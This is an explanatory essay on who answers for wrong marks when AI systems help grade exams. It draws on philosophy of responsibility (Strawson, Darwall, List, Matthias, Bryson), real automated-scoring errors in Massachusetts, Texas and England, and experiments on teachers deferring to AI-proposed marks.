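So the rule is a decision, though one with good reasons behind it. An exam board could likewise require a person's name beside each mark, without first working out whether a machine could feel sorry or own its values. The student with the 48 would then know whom to ask. If the board named its marking system instead, she would know where the mark came from but would have to find out for herself who would defend it.

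## Blame, sanctions and putting a wrong mark right

Suppose a review finds that the essay does have a good second example on page three, which the AI system and the examiner both overlooked. The essay deserved 54, and the student should have passed. Somebody has to change the mark, but by then the university place may have gone to someone else. The student may also want an apology, some money, or a promise that other students won't lose marks in the same way. Accountability in the narrow sense requires that someone could fairly blame or sanction an AI system for the mistake, and whether they could depends on what blame and sanctions are for.

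### What consequences do

Consequences do at least five things: they express blame, recognise a claim, deter, compensate and correct.

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) discusses blame as one of the "reactive attitudes", a family that includes resentment, gratitude and guilt. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) explains that these attitudes respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If someone steps on your toe, it may hurt just as much if they tripped, but you will resent it far more if they meant to do it. Similarly, the student has more reason to resent an examiner who skipped page three to finish early than one who read it carefully and misunderstood it.

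Strawson contrasted these attitudes with an objective attitude, in which we see someone as a problem to manage or treat. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of severe mental illness, where we stop resenting what people do because we don't think it shows a lack of good will. The notes also stress that attitudes like resentment belong to the person reacting. So a student's anger at a marking system doesn't show that the system is a fitting target for it.

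Recognising a claim is different from blaming. Darwall, in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, argues that some reasons for acting depend on another person's authority to demand the action. A review of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* illustrates this with a promise to bring somebody butter. The promiser has a good reason to bring it, but is also accountable to the other person, who can demand it. An exam board likewise has many reasons to correct a wrong mark, such as keeping its statistics accurate. If it changed the 48 during routine database maintenance and told nobody why, the mark would be right, but the board would not have acknowledged that the student was entitled to the correction.

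In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall adds that being accountable involves having the standing to make legitimate demands as well as receive them. If the board blames an examiner for rushing, she can reply that it gave her too many scripts. An LLM could write the same complaint, but it isn't obvious that anyone owes it more time.

Deterring a party from making a mistake can require a very different sum from compensating for the resulting loss. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, the computer scientist Bryson (2018) recalls the large award to an elderly woman who was badly burned by McDonald's coffee. In Bryson's view, the award was so large because a smaller one would not have persuaded the company to serve cooler coffee.

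Suppose rereading every essay near the pass mark costs a board £40,000 a year, and the regulator catches a board that skips the rereading only one year in four. A board that cared only about money would skip it unless the fine was above £40,000 ÷ 0.25 = £160,000. A student who lost a year because of a wrong mark might need only £10,000 to make up for it, so compensating the student in full would not be enough to change the board's behaviour.

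Correction can mean changing the mark, changing whatever produced it, or both.

### What could happen to the marker

A board and a regulator have several ways to respond to the wrong 48:

| Response | What it can do | Who or what bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the system | Correct later marks | The system changes, but the developer or board pays |
| Withdrawing the system | Prevent more mistakes and deter developers | The developer loses business |
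| Fining the owner | Express blame and deter, and compensate if the student gets the money | The owner |
| Publishing a record of the error | Express blame, deter, and recognise other students' claims if it invites them to come forward | The owner's reputation suffers, and people trust the system less |

None of these responses changes the 48. The board has to correct that mark separately and look for other students whose second examples the system missed.

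Retraining is the only sanction that changes the system, and it fits Strawson's objective attitude well. The developer treats the mistake as a fault and adjusts the network until the fault goes away. An examiner sent for retraining also changes, but she can understand that she let a student down and may be embarrassed about it.

People are deterred when they know about a penalty in advance and act to avoid it. The numerical penalties that developers sometimes give a model for bad answers during training don't work this way. A board could try to deter an LLM by adding a threat of withdrawal to its instructions, and the LLM might mark more carefully because it has learned from text by people who take threats seriously. However, an empty threat would work just as well, and carrying out the threat would make no difference to the next session unless somebody mentioned it in the instructions.

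If the board withdraws the system, future students are safer and other developers have a reason to test their products better. But the system itself may not have lost anything. A suspended examiner loses income and professional standing, whereas the model behind the marking system may still be in use elsewhere, such as drafting letters for a hospital.

Bryson thinks no penalty a court could impose would matter to an AI system as it does to a human. She argues that the human dislike of isolation and lost status affects the whole person, whereas engineers build machines out of separate modules. She imagines a robot with a bomb that explodes if the robot is alone for five minutes. Isolation would then be far worse for the robot than for a person, but it would not distress the rest of the robot.

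That argument works better for the robot than for an LLM, which is much less neatly divided into modules. An LLM can write that it would hate to be switched off, but it can also write the opposite if someone asks it to, so the sentence is poor evidence either way. Bryson also asks what right anyone would have to build something that can suffer and then sell it. This seems a good reason not to make a marking system able to suffer just so that a board has something to punish.

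A fine falls on the owner and can also make the owner take part in the process. Kun describes how Magna Carta in 1215 allowed 25 barons to use force if the king ignored their complaints, since a powerful king might otherwise have refused to explain himself. An LLM will normally reply to any question, so the board and the developer are the ones who may need this kind of pressure.

A public record looks more like a penalty for the system, because its marks lose credibility. *Assertions*, a reply to the philosopher Peter Graham, describes a view on which the risk of losing others' trust makes people careful not to claim things without good evidence. The record could warn other boards about the marking system. But a faulty thermometer also loses credibility without becoming more careful. The record might make the system's developer more careful, though.

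### Companies don't feel anything either

People regularly hold companies and exam boards to account even though these have no feelings, so something may not need feelings to bear a sanction.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks they show how an AI system could be responsible too. He counts an organised group as an agent if it has beliefs of some kind about how things are, has goals, and acts on both. An exam board keeps data about its marking, aims to keep standards steady and issues grades, so it plausibly qualifies. To be fit to be held responsible, List says, an agent must also meet three further conditions:

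- it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond to those judgements
- it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to make them
- it has enough control to choose between its options.

None of these conditions involves feeling. List thinks consciousness matters for whether something has rights for its own sake, but not for whether it can be responsible. He also suggests that organisations are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

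List's example of why this matters is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have solved this problem. He had already defended civil and even criminal liability for companies on similar grounds in *Group Responsibility* (2019). He doesn't argue that something must be responsible simply because no person is. A hurricane, for example, can do enormous damage without being responsible for it. In 2021 he thought that existing AI systems did not yet meet his conditions.

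The comparison with companies shows that a party can be accountable without having feelings of its own. It also suggests that people can reasonably blame something that feels nothing. If an exam board knew that its system marked too harshly and didn't correct it, a student could reasonably resent the board's policy, which would show indifference to students even if every employee was fond of them.

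But a board differs from a marking system in ways that matter a great deal when something goes wrong. Most obviously, the board has staff who can understand why the mistake matters. List replies that it is enough for the organisation as a whole to respond to reasons, and that an AI system might do this by some other mechanism. This is a fair answer about giving reasons, but the board would need to show that its system had such a mechanism.

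The people at a board also have something to lose. Bryson argues that penalties for a company work only to the extent that the people who really control it suffer when it does wrong. A shell company is a legal person like any other, but it may have been set up so that it can go bankrupt, and fining it is pointless if its founders have kept their money elsewhere.

A shell company may be hard to deter because it has no money and no plans, rather than because nobody suffers, which is Bryson's explanation. According to List, a profit-maximising firm may be closer to the economist's ideal of a self-interested agent than any human being. A firm could respond to fines because its budget rules required it to, and software could follow similar rules. So deterrence may work on an agent without feelings, as long as the agent has something to lose and acts to keep it.

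Current marking systems don't normally have money of their own or a goal of keeping it. A developer could perhaps supply both, but this might make the marking worse. Students rarely complain that a mark is too high, so a system that lost money whenever a student successfully challenged a mark would have an incentive to mark generously. A human-run board may have the same incentive, but a regulator can also penalise it for letting standards slip.

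A board's legal identity also outlasts its staff, so if it promises in August to reread all the affected essays, students can still hold it to that promise in November. The law could give a marking system some of this continuity by granting it its own legal identity and its own money.

### Giving the system a legal identity and money

A legal person is anything that has its own legal rights and duties. A company isn't human, but it can own property, sign contracts and be taken to court. List quotes a 2017 European Parliament report that asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". According to Bryson, the Commission soon dismissed the idea. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports that some scholars and policymakers still think giving AI limited legal standing could make liability easier to assign and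 deter careless design.

Suppose a marking system becomes a legal person with £50,000 in its account. It marks 10,000 scripts and gets 200 seriously wrong, as in the earlier example, and each of those students is owed £1,000. The students are owed £200,000 in total, but the account holds only £50,000, so each gets £250. If the system alone is liable, the board and the developer lose at most the £50,000 they put into the account, even if they chose to use the system without testing it.

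Insurance would help the students more. A £200,000 policy would pay all of them, and the insurer could raise the premium after a bad year, which would give whoever paid it a reason to improve the marking. But a car doesn't have to be a legal person for its owner's insurance to pay someone it injures, and a board could likewise buy this insurance in its own name.

In a 2017 article with the law professors Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant, Bryson developed her objection that electronic persons would shield the people behind the system. A company could replace its employees with AI and limit its liability to the cost of setting up the AI's legal identity. She warns of "bazillions of new shell companies on wheels" if manufacturers could do this with driverless cars.

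Something similar happened in the 1980s with the International Tin Council, a legal person set up by a group of governments, which were its members. The Council borrowed heavily to trade in tin, and when the price collapsed it could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the English courts rejected their claims because their contracts were with the Council. A student with a claim against a bankrupt marking system might likewise find that the board had never legally owed her anything.

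List answers that making an AI system a legal person need not excuse the people involved, just as making a company a legal person need not excuse its directors. He is right that the law could keep them liable. But if the board remains liable for all 200 wrong marks, the system's separate identity adds little that insurance couldn't provide, and if the board doesn't, the students have good reason to worry. List would grant legal personhood only if it served the interests of human beings and others who matter in their own right, and he suspects it wouldn't while AI systems have limited autonomy.

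He also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. An exam board seems to meet this requirement, because it could already answer for marks before it bought any AI. An agreement with the developer would therefore mainly settle which of them pays.

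### Whether a marker beyond sanction can give a verdict

If nobody can sanction an AI system, perhaps it never gave the essay a 48 in the way an examiner does. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it. They include the second requirement because assertion is a social practice with norms. They say an LLM that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. If developers train it further to give correct answers, it may meet the first requirement but still fails the second.

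An official mark is a verdict, not an ordinary assertion, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it. But marking is also a social practice with norms, and an argument like theirs would go as follows:

1. To give a verdict, one must take part in a practice whose norms others can enforce against one.
2. Others can enforce norms against a participant only if they can sanction it.
3. Nobody can sanction a current marking system.
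4. So a current marking system cannot give a verdict.

The second premise is doubtful if "sanction" means a formal penalty. A judge on a country's highest court may have no superior who can punish her for a bad decision, but she still gives verdicts. However, other people can criticise her and trust her judgement less, and she can take this into account in her next case. If this counts as a sanction, the argument is more plausible, but an AI system that remembered criticism and marked differently because of it might then begin to qualify. Butlin and Viebahn's requirement would rule out today's systems but not every possible one.

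Other philosophers resist the idea that an LLM says nothing of its own. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we can make sense of our conversations with chatbots only if we attribute what they say to the chatbots themselves, not their owners. A student who argues with the marking system does seem to treat it as the speaker. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position and calls chatbots "proto-assertors".

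These may be better descriptions of the conversation, but however the student talks to the system, an official mark depends on the board's authority. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly think that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. If the board adopts the 48 as its own mark, the student can challenge the board over it and a regulator can penalise the board. If the board says the 48 was only the system's verdict, the mark seems to lack the authority needed to fail the student.

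## Who answers if the AI system cannot

A student who complains about the mark of 48 could spend months writing to one office after another. The marker followed the exam board's procedure, the board bought a system that had done well in tests, and the company that sold the system built it on another company's model. They may all have acted sensibly even though the mark is wrong. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

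### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator answers for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, because the manual tells her what it will do and so gives her control over it. If the machine doesn't work as specified, the manufacturer answers for it. For example, someone who burns the house down while using an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

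Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. A lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower might leave an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer chose a sound method of learning but couldn't predict what the lift would learn in that building. The argument can be put like this:

1. People can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if that person had enough knowledge and control.
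2. What a learning machine does depends on what it has learned, which neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So people cannot fairly blame either of them for it.

If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society would have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

The wrong 48 seems to fit. Nobody told the system to overlook the second example on page three, and each candidate for blame can point to something it didn't know:

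| Candidate | What it decided | What it could not easily know |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | To sign off the 48 | What the system had missed, unless she read the essay closely |
| Department, if a university did the marking | How long markers get for each essay | Which essays needed longer |
| Exam board | To use the system, and how to test it | Which scripts the system would misread |
| Vendor | What to build, and what to tell the board about its errors | How carefully the board's markers would read |
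| Model developer | How to train the model | That anyone would mark this exam with it |

But the second premise is much stronger for the lift than for the marking system. Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while they work and must make mistakes to learn. An LLM's network normally stays fixed while it marks, so a board can test it on old scripts in spring and expect it to mark similarly in June. Older scoring engines are fixed too. Texas officials stress that theirs does not learn from one response to the next, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

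The board might also say that it knew the system's error rate and judged it acceptable. Matthias rejects this kind of answer, noting in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, a particular lift may still go wrong. The same is true of a single mark, but the board still has to answer for choosing the system. Similarly, Matthias says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings.

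He also considers having a human expert check every result and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because the program is meant to help in places that have no experienced pathologist. Exam boards, however, already employ thousands of examiners. If nobody reads a script, it is because reading takes time and costs money, and a board that gives up control to save money can't use its lack of control as an excuse.

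### Too little responsibility or too much

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides philosophers into three groups. Some doubt that responsibility gaps exist, some accept that they exist but aren't very concerned, and some think they are a serious problem.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technology. People have always had to work out after an accident who should explain, apologise or change their ways, and a wrong AI mark may make this harder but not impossible. That is plausible, but unless someone is obliged to take part, the process can still end without anyone replying to the student.

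Other philosophers think that AI leaves us with too many responsible people. The marker could have read page three, the board could have tested the system on essays with short examples, and the vendor could have warned the board about such essays. Responsibility doesn't come in a fixed amount, so blaming the vendor needn't excuse the marker. For most wrong marks, it's probably more accurate to say that several people are responsible than that nobody is. That may not help the student much, though, because people who are each partly responsible can each wait for somebody else to answer.

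*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is making such gaps possible. An examiner might well be relieved if she no longer had to decide who fails, but marking rarely involves a tragic choice in the usual sense, where every option wrongs somebody. Giving the essay the 54 it deserved, for example, would have wronged nobody.

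Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. According to *Responsibility gaps and technology*, the debate repeats an older one about how much weight to give reactive attitudes such as resentment. If being responsible mainly means deserving resentment, there is a responsibility gap wherever nobody deserves it. But a board can be accountable or liable for a mark without being to blame for it. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

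### Taking responsibility with a signature

If nobody is already responsible for the 48, perhaps somebody can volunteer to be. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener asks whether people can take on responsibility at will. They can certainly take on duties this way, as they do when they make a promise.

Rupp (2026) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts*, a guide for American education departments, with some help from an AI tool. He states that he "retains full responsibility" for its content, so a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to write to, even if the tool drafted the sentence.

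People can choose to be accountable or liable more easily than they can choose to be at fault. A board that promises in May to answer for all its marks will owe the student an explanation in August, even if nobody was careless. But the promise doesn't make the board careless, just as a neighbour who offers to pay for a broken window doesn't become the person who broke it.

A marker's sign-off looks like a promise of this kind. It also resembles Matthias's account of operators, who accept responsibility for a machine by running it according to the manual. But no manual lists the essays that the marking system will misread, so the marker can find out only by reading them. Unless she has time to read the essays and permission to change the marks, she has taken on a duty that she can't carry out. If she must click "accept" before the university will pay her, it is also doubtful that she took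 on the duty voluntarily.

A marker who properly signs off a grade becomes one of the people responsible for it, but the board remains responsible too, because it chose the system and asked her to sign.

### Many hands

Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 about the problem of many hands in computing. When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to find one who is responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

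This can happen even if nothing about the AI system is unpredictable. Suppose the developer knows its model tends to skim the end of long documents, and says so on page 60 of the technical documentation. The vendor reads this and assumes the board will test for it. The board does test the system, but only on one-page essays. The marker hears that the system has passed its tests and reads page three of a long essay quickly. Together they knew enough to prevent the mistake, but none of them knew all of it.

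New Jersey's state tests involve a similar chain of organisations. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that the state is paying a company called Cambium $58.7 million over two years for new tests. Software scores most of the writing, and people provided by another company score the responses it flags. Cambium had also worked on the Texas tests. In 2025 the Dallas school district sent back thousands of those tests that had been scored by machine, and nearly 40% returned with higher scores. Cambium did not respond to questions about the errors in Dallas, and New Jersey officials said that they could not comment on another state's scoring. New Jersey's education commissioner, who had helped to design the Texas testing system in her previous job, didn't respond to a request for comment either. None of them had to answer a reporter, but a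 parent in New Jersey might reasonably ask the same question, and it isn't obvious who would have to reply.

One remedy is to gather the knowledge in one place. Rupp recommends that vendors give the state a full inventory of the AI components in a test, with their purposes and known limitations. He also defines an AI incident broadly, to include any unexpected effect on scores that departs materially from how the component should perform. If the vendor has to report such incidents, the education department can better answer a parent who writes to it.

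### The nearest human

It can also be too easy to blame one person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

An hourly-paid marker is a likely candidate. Suppose a university department introduces AI marking and expects her to approve 12 essays an hour, each 1,500 words long. At 250 words a minute, she needs six minutes to read an essay but has only five, so she can't finish it, let alone compare it with the mark scheme. She didn't choose the system, can't change its instructions, and may never have heard about its weakness with short examples. But her name is beside the 48, and when the mistake comes to light, the department's easiest response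 is to stop hiring her and give the next marker the same 12 essays an hour.

If another competent marker would probably have made the same mistake under the same conditions, most of the blame belongs to whoever set those conditions. But the last person to handle a mark sometimes does deserve blame. If a marker had half an hour for each essay and skipped page three to finish early, the student can fairly blame her, even though the AI system made the same mistake first.

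### Who explained, who was judged and who paid

After the pandemic stopped England's summer exams in 2020, Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. It was not a learning system. People had written the formula and could work out its results in advance, so nobody could claim that the results came from something the model had learned. Ofqual had to explain the model in public. The government then let students have their teachers' grades where these were higher, but some had already lost university places. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned about a week after the change.

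In Massachusetts, a trained scoring engine made the mistakes. The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) had been interested in automated essay scoring since at least 2018, and told the state board that automated scoring could get results to students, parents and schools more quickly (Massachusetts DESE, 2019). The department also accepted responsibility for the scoring in advance. Its *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2024) says that people check a share of the engine's scores and that DESE "monitors all scoring", human and automated.

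In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores on the state test, the MCAS, didn't match the essays. The teacher told the principal and the district, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, said that two essays were off by one and two points, and that a third had scored 0 out of 7 when she would have given it 6. According to the newsletter ClassCloud, she personally reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the AI scoring engine had taken points from students who quoted the passage without quotation marks.

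DESE put the total at about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. It said this averaged one or two students in each of the 145 affected districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

DESE gave an explanation only after a television station had reported the story, and it said there had been a temporary technical issue without saying what it was. Cognia, the testing contractor responsible for the scoring, investigated the problem itself and made sure that the affected essays got new scores. Boston.com's report mentions no penalty for Cognia or anyone else, and no payment to the districts, though Lowell's staff had done much of the checking.

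DESE credited the discovery to its discrepancy period, when districts can report errors in preliminary results. But Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) scheduled that period for 6–11 August, about three weeks after the teacher raised the problem. The department used the same kind of check again in August 2026, according to its *Student Assessment Updates*.

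In Massachusetts, the department answered for the scores and the students got them corrected, so there wasn't really a responsibility gap. But nobody independent seems to have judged what happened, and a student who wanted to know why an essay got 0 would have learned very little from the phrase "technical issue".

Texas is clearer about who pays. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that a district that asks for a new score owes $50 per test if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. It also reports that districts made 64,489 requests about the reading tests in spring 2026, and that the state raised more than 13,300 scores. If each of the other requests concerned one test whose score didn't change, the districts owed about $2.5 million. The state's education agency says that having people score every essay would cost it an extra $15–20 million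 a year. The state therefore saves money by using the engine, while the districts pay for part of the checking.

People had given 42% of the scores that Texas raised, so the $50 fee applies to challenges to human grading as well as to the computer's. The fee also discourages requests. Government Technology reports that Dallas limited the number of tests it sent back because of the cost. Some wrong scores may have gone uncorrected because nobody wanted to risk $50 on challenging them.

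Under a new policy, Texas also rescored the essay of any student whose reading total was within one point of the next performance level, without waiting for a request. An exam board with a similar rule and a two-mark margin would have looked at the 48 again before the student lost a place.

### Who researchers think should answer

Research on AI in universities is often vague about who answers for it. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers* (Poudyal, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 366 publications on generative AI in higher education from November 2022 to August 2026. These texts mentioned AI 2,050 times, more than any other actor, and usually described it as doing something, such as creating or supporting. They mentioned the companies that develop and provide it only 25 times.

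Poudyal then collected 166 expressions of obligation, such as "must", "should" and "accountable for", and sorted them by who was supposed to act:

| Who has the obligation | Expressions |
|---|---|
| Institutions or policy | 37 |
| "Curriculum", "assessment" and the like, standing in for institutions or educators | 30 |
| Educators | 20 |
| Researchers or authors | 18 |
| AI systems | 12 |
| Students | 6 |
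| Providers or developers | 2 |
| Other people, or no real obligation | 8 |
| Nobody in particular | 33 |

The 12 expressions about AI systems concerned how people should use, describe or restrict them, and none assigned consequences to the systems. Only one sentence in the collection explicitly linked AI with accountability, and it said that AI is not accountable.

This is evidence about how researchers write, and they could all be mistaken about AI. Poudyal also coded the expressions alone, and an abstract leaves out much of what a paper says. The more useful finding may be that these writers rarely make the vendor or the developer responsible for anything, and often state a duty without saying whose it is. An exam board, a vendor and a marker could all agree that "AI marks should be verified" while each expects one of the others to do it.

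Poudyal recommends naming the responsible party, the decision, the action required, the standard, the audience and the consequence if that party fails. For the disputed essay, the board could promise to explain any AI-assisted mark to the student who received it, using the mark scheme. It could also promise a free re-mark by another examiner if it can't give that explanation.

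## Whether a human check is enough

If an exam board can't hold an AI system accountable for a grade, it will usually offer a human check instead. The value of that check depends on what the person does before signing off on the grade.

Somebody who adopts a mark by signing for it has normally also judged the work, by reading it and comparing it with the mark scheme. But a head of department can sign a list of 300 marks without opening an essay. If a student then questions one of the marks, the head will have to read that essay for the first time to reply.

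*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) quotes an English teacher whose pupils came to find out "if the grade was accurate and what it really meant". Many teachers in the study thought answering such questions was an essential part of their role. A teacher who had only clicked "accept" on the AI's grade would have found them hard to answer.

### What the reviewer needs

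To answer for the mark of 48, a reviewer has to see the essay itself, because a system that overlooked the example on page three will probably leave it out of a summary too. She has to know the subject and the standard well enough to have marked the essay without help. She also needs time to read it and the authority to change the 48 to 54 without asking permission or losing work for being slow. If any of these is missing, she risks becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision that other people made.

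The remaining condition is that the reviewer forms her own view of the essay, independently of the proposed mark. She can read every word and still fail to do this. Suppose a competent examiner could defend any mark from 46 to 54, where 50 is a pass. A reviewer who first sees a proposed mark of 48 will probably ask whether anything is wrong with it, find nothing, and sign. She would have signed a 52 just as readily. Her check can stop a 30 or a 70, but between 46 and 54 the system's proposal determines the mark, and therefore whether the student passes.

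If the student asks in August why the essay failed, this reviewer can say that 48 was a reasonable mark, but she never worked out what mark she thought the essay deserved.

### A wrong mark with an AI label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark less when they believe an AI system gave it. In an online survey, 1,339 teachers in Greece each read a short invented case showing a pupil's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI grading system had.

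The mark of 5 that teachers were shown was always wrong. A list beside the exercise stated which of its five parts were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. A computer assigned each teacher at random to one of the four combinations of label and error. The researchers then measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one, which would be 3 for a teacher who kept the 5.

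| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The adjusted difference controls for the teacher's county, subject, age, experience and other factors. For the harsh mark it is 0.30 points, which is 22% of the gap that remained under a colleague's label. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. An effect of 0.30 points out of 10 would be three marks out of 100, which is more than the two marks by which the disputed essay failed.

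For the lenient mark, Goulas and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the label. This does not show that teachers corrected the mark equally well under both labels, because the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark.

Even when the suggested mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers left nearly half of the harsh error in place, although the list made the right mark almost obvious. But every group saw a suggested mark. Some teachers might have given a 6 or a 7 without one, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing the 5.

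The label's effect is clearer than the reason for it. The teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on qualities such as ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Because the teachers gave these ratings after marking, they might also have rated the AI highly to justify having agreed with it.

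Teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most clearly to the harsh AI mark. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents this as one of the study's most striking findings, but the paper warns that some of the groups' intervals overlap and that readers should interpret the differences cautiously.

The researchers registered the experiment before running it, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The public entry, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a planned sample of 600 teachers and a comparison of the two labels. It doesn't mention harsh and lenient versions, so the public record shows that the comparison of labels was planned, but not that the contrast between harsh and lenient marks was.

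A vignette is good for isolating a cause but much worse for showing how often reviewers miss mistakes at work. Everyone in the harsh version saw the same mark and evidence, so the random label is the best explanation for the difference. But the median teacher spent about seven minutes on the whole survey and marked only one exercise in the experiment itself, with no consequences for a real pupil. A reviewer might take more care over a real essay, or less over the two-hundredth one. A real essay also comes without a list of its correct parts. Goulas and colleagues infer that experts would be even less likely to catch subtler errors, but concede that ambiguity might prompt stronger independent judgement.

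A board could find out by running a similar test on its own reviewers. It already uses seeds to check examiners, and it could attach deliberately wrong AI marks to some of those seeds. If reviewers changed only half of those marks, the board would know that its human check often misses the AI's errors.

### Judging before looking

Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the pull of a number someone has already seen, and "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine's advice. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, found a very large effect of this kind. They gave 214 university teachers the same course paper with a made-up report on how much of it AI had written. The average mark was 73.3 out of 100 when the reported figure was 7%, and 60.6 when it was 87%. When the 87% report also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red and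 prompted teachers to review them, the average was 51.6.

Some of that fall could be reasonable, since a teacher may want to give less credit for work that the student didn't write. But the teachers' ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, from 4.49 to 2.89 out of 7, and the structure was the same whoever wrote it. A detection report differs from a proposed mark, and Du and colleagues chose two extreme percentages. Still, seeing the percentage first seems to have changed how the teachers read the same pages.

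One possible remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom situations. One group chose before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answers, while another saw the advice first. The advice was sound in six situations and misleading in the other six.

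When the advice was misleading, the trainees who judged first reached the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They copied the misleading advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the other group. When the advice was sound, the two groups did about equally well, at 65.2% and 66.2%, though the study was not designed to show that judging first does no harm. Judging first did not always protect trainees from misleading advice. In about one in ten of the misleading cases, those who had started with the right answer gave it up.

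These choices were about teaching rather than marks, and Yan had not publicly registered the analysis in advance. But marking software could easily copy the procedure by asking the reviewer for a mark and a one-sentence reason before showing her the AI's mark. The board would also have a record in August of what she thought in June.

People can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists didn't improve their average performance, because they gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information when they weren't. Examiners could easily make that second mistake. If a reviewer and an AI system both skim the end of an essay, their agreement on a mark of 48 is much weaker confirmation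 than it looks.

In the paper's 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can overcome these errors, it is usually best to give a case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help. For marking, that would mean fewer reviewers approving marks the AI has proposed. Examiners would mark more scripts entirely by themselves, and the AI would mark some scripts without any person judging them.

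Just warning reviewers is easier and may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment, unrelated to marking, in which 93% of people who had been warned said they noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. However, the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, said to Monash Business School that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

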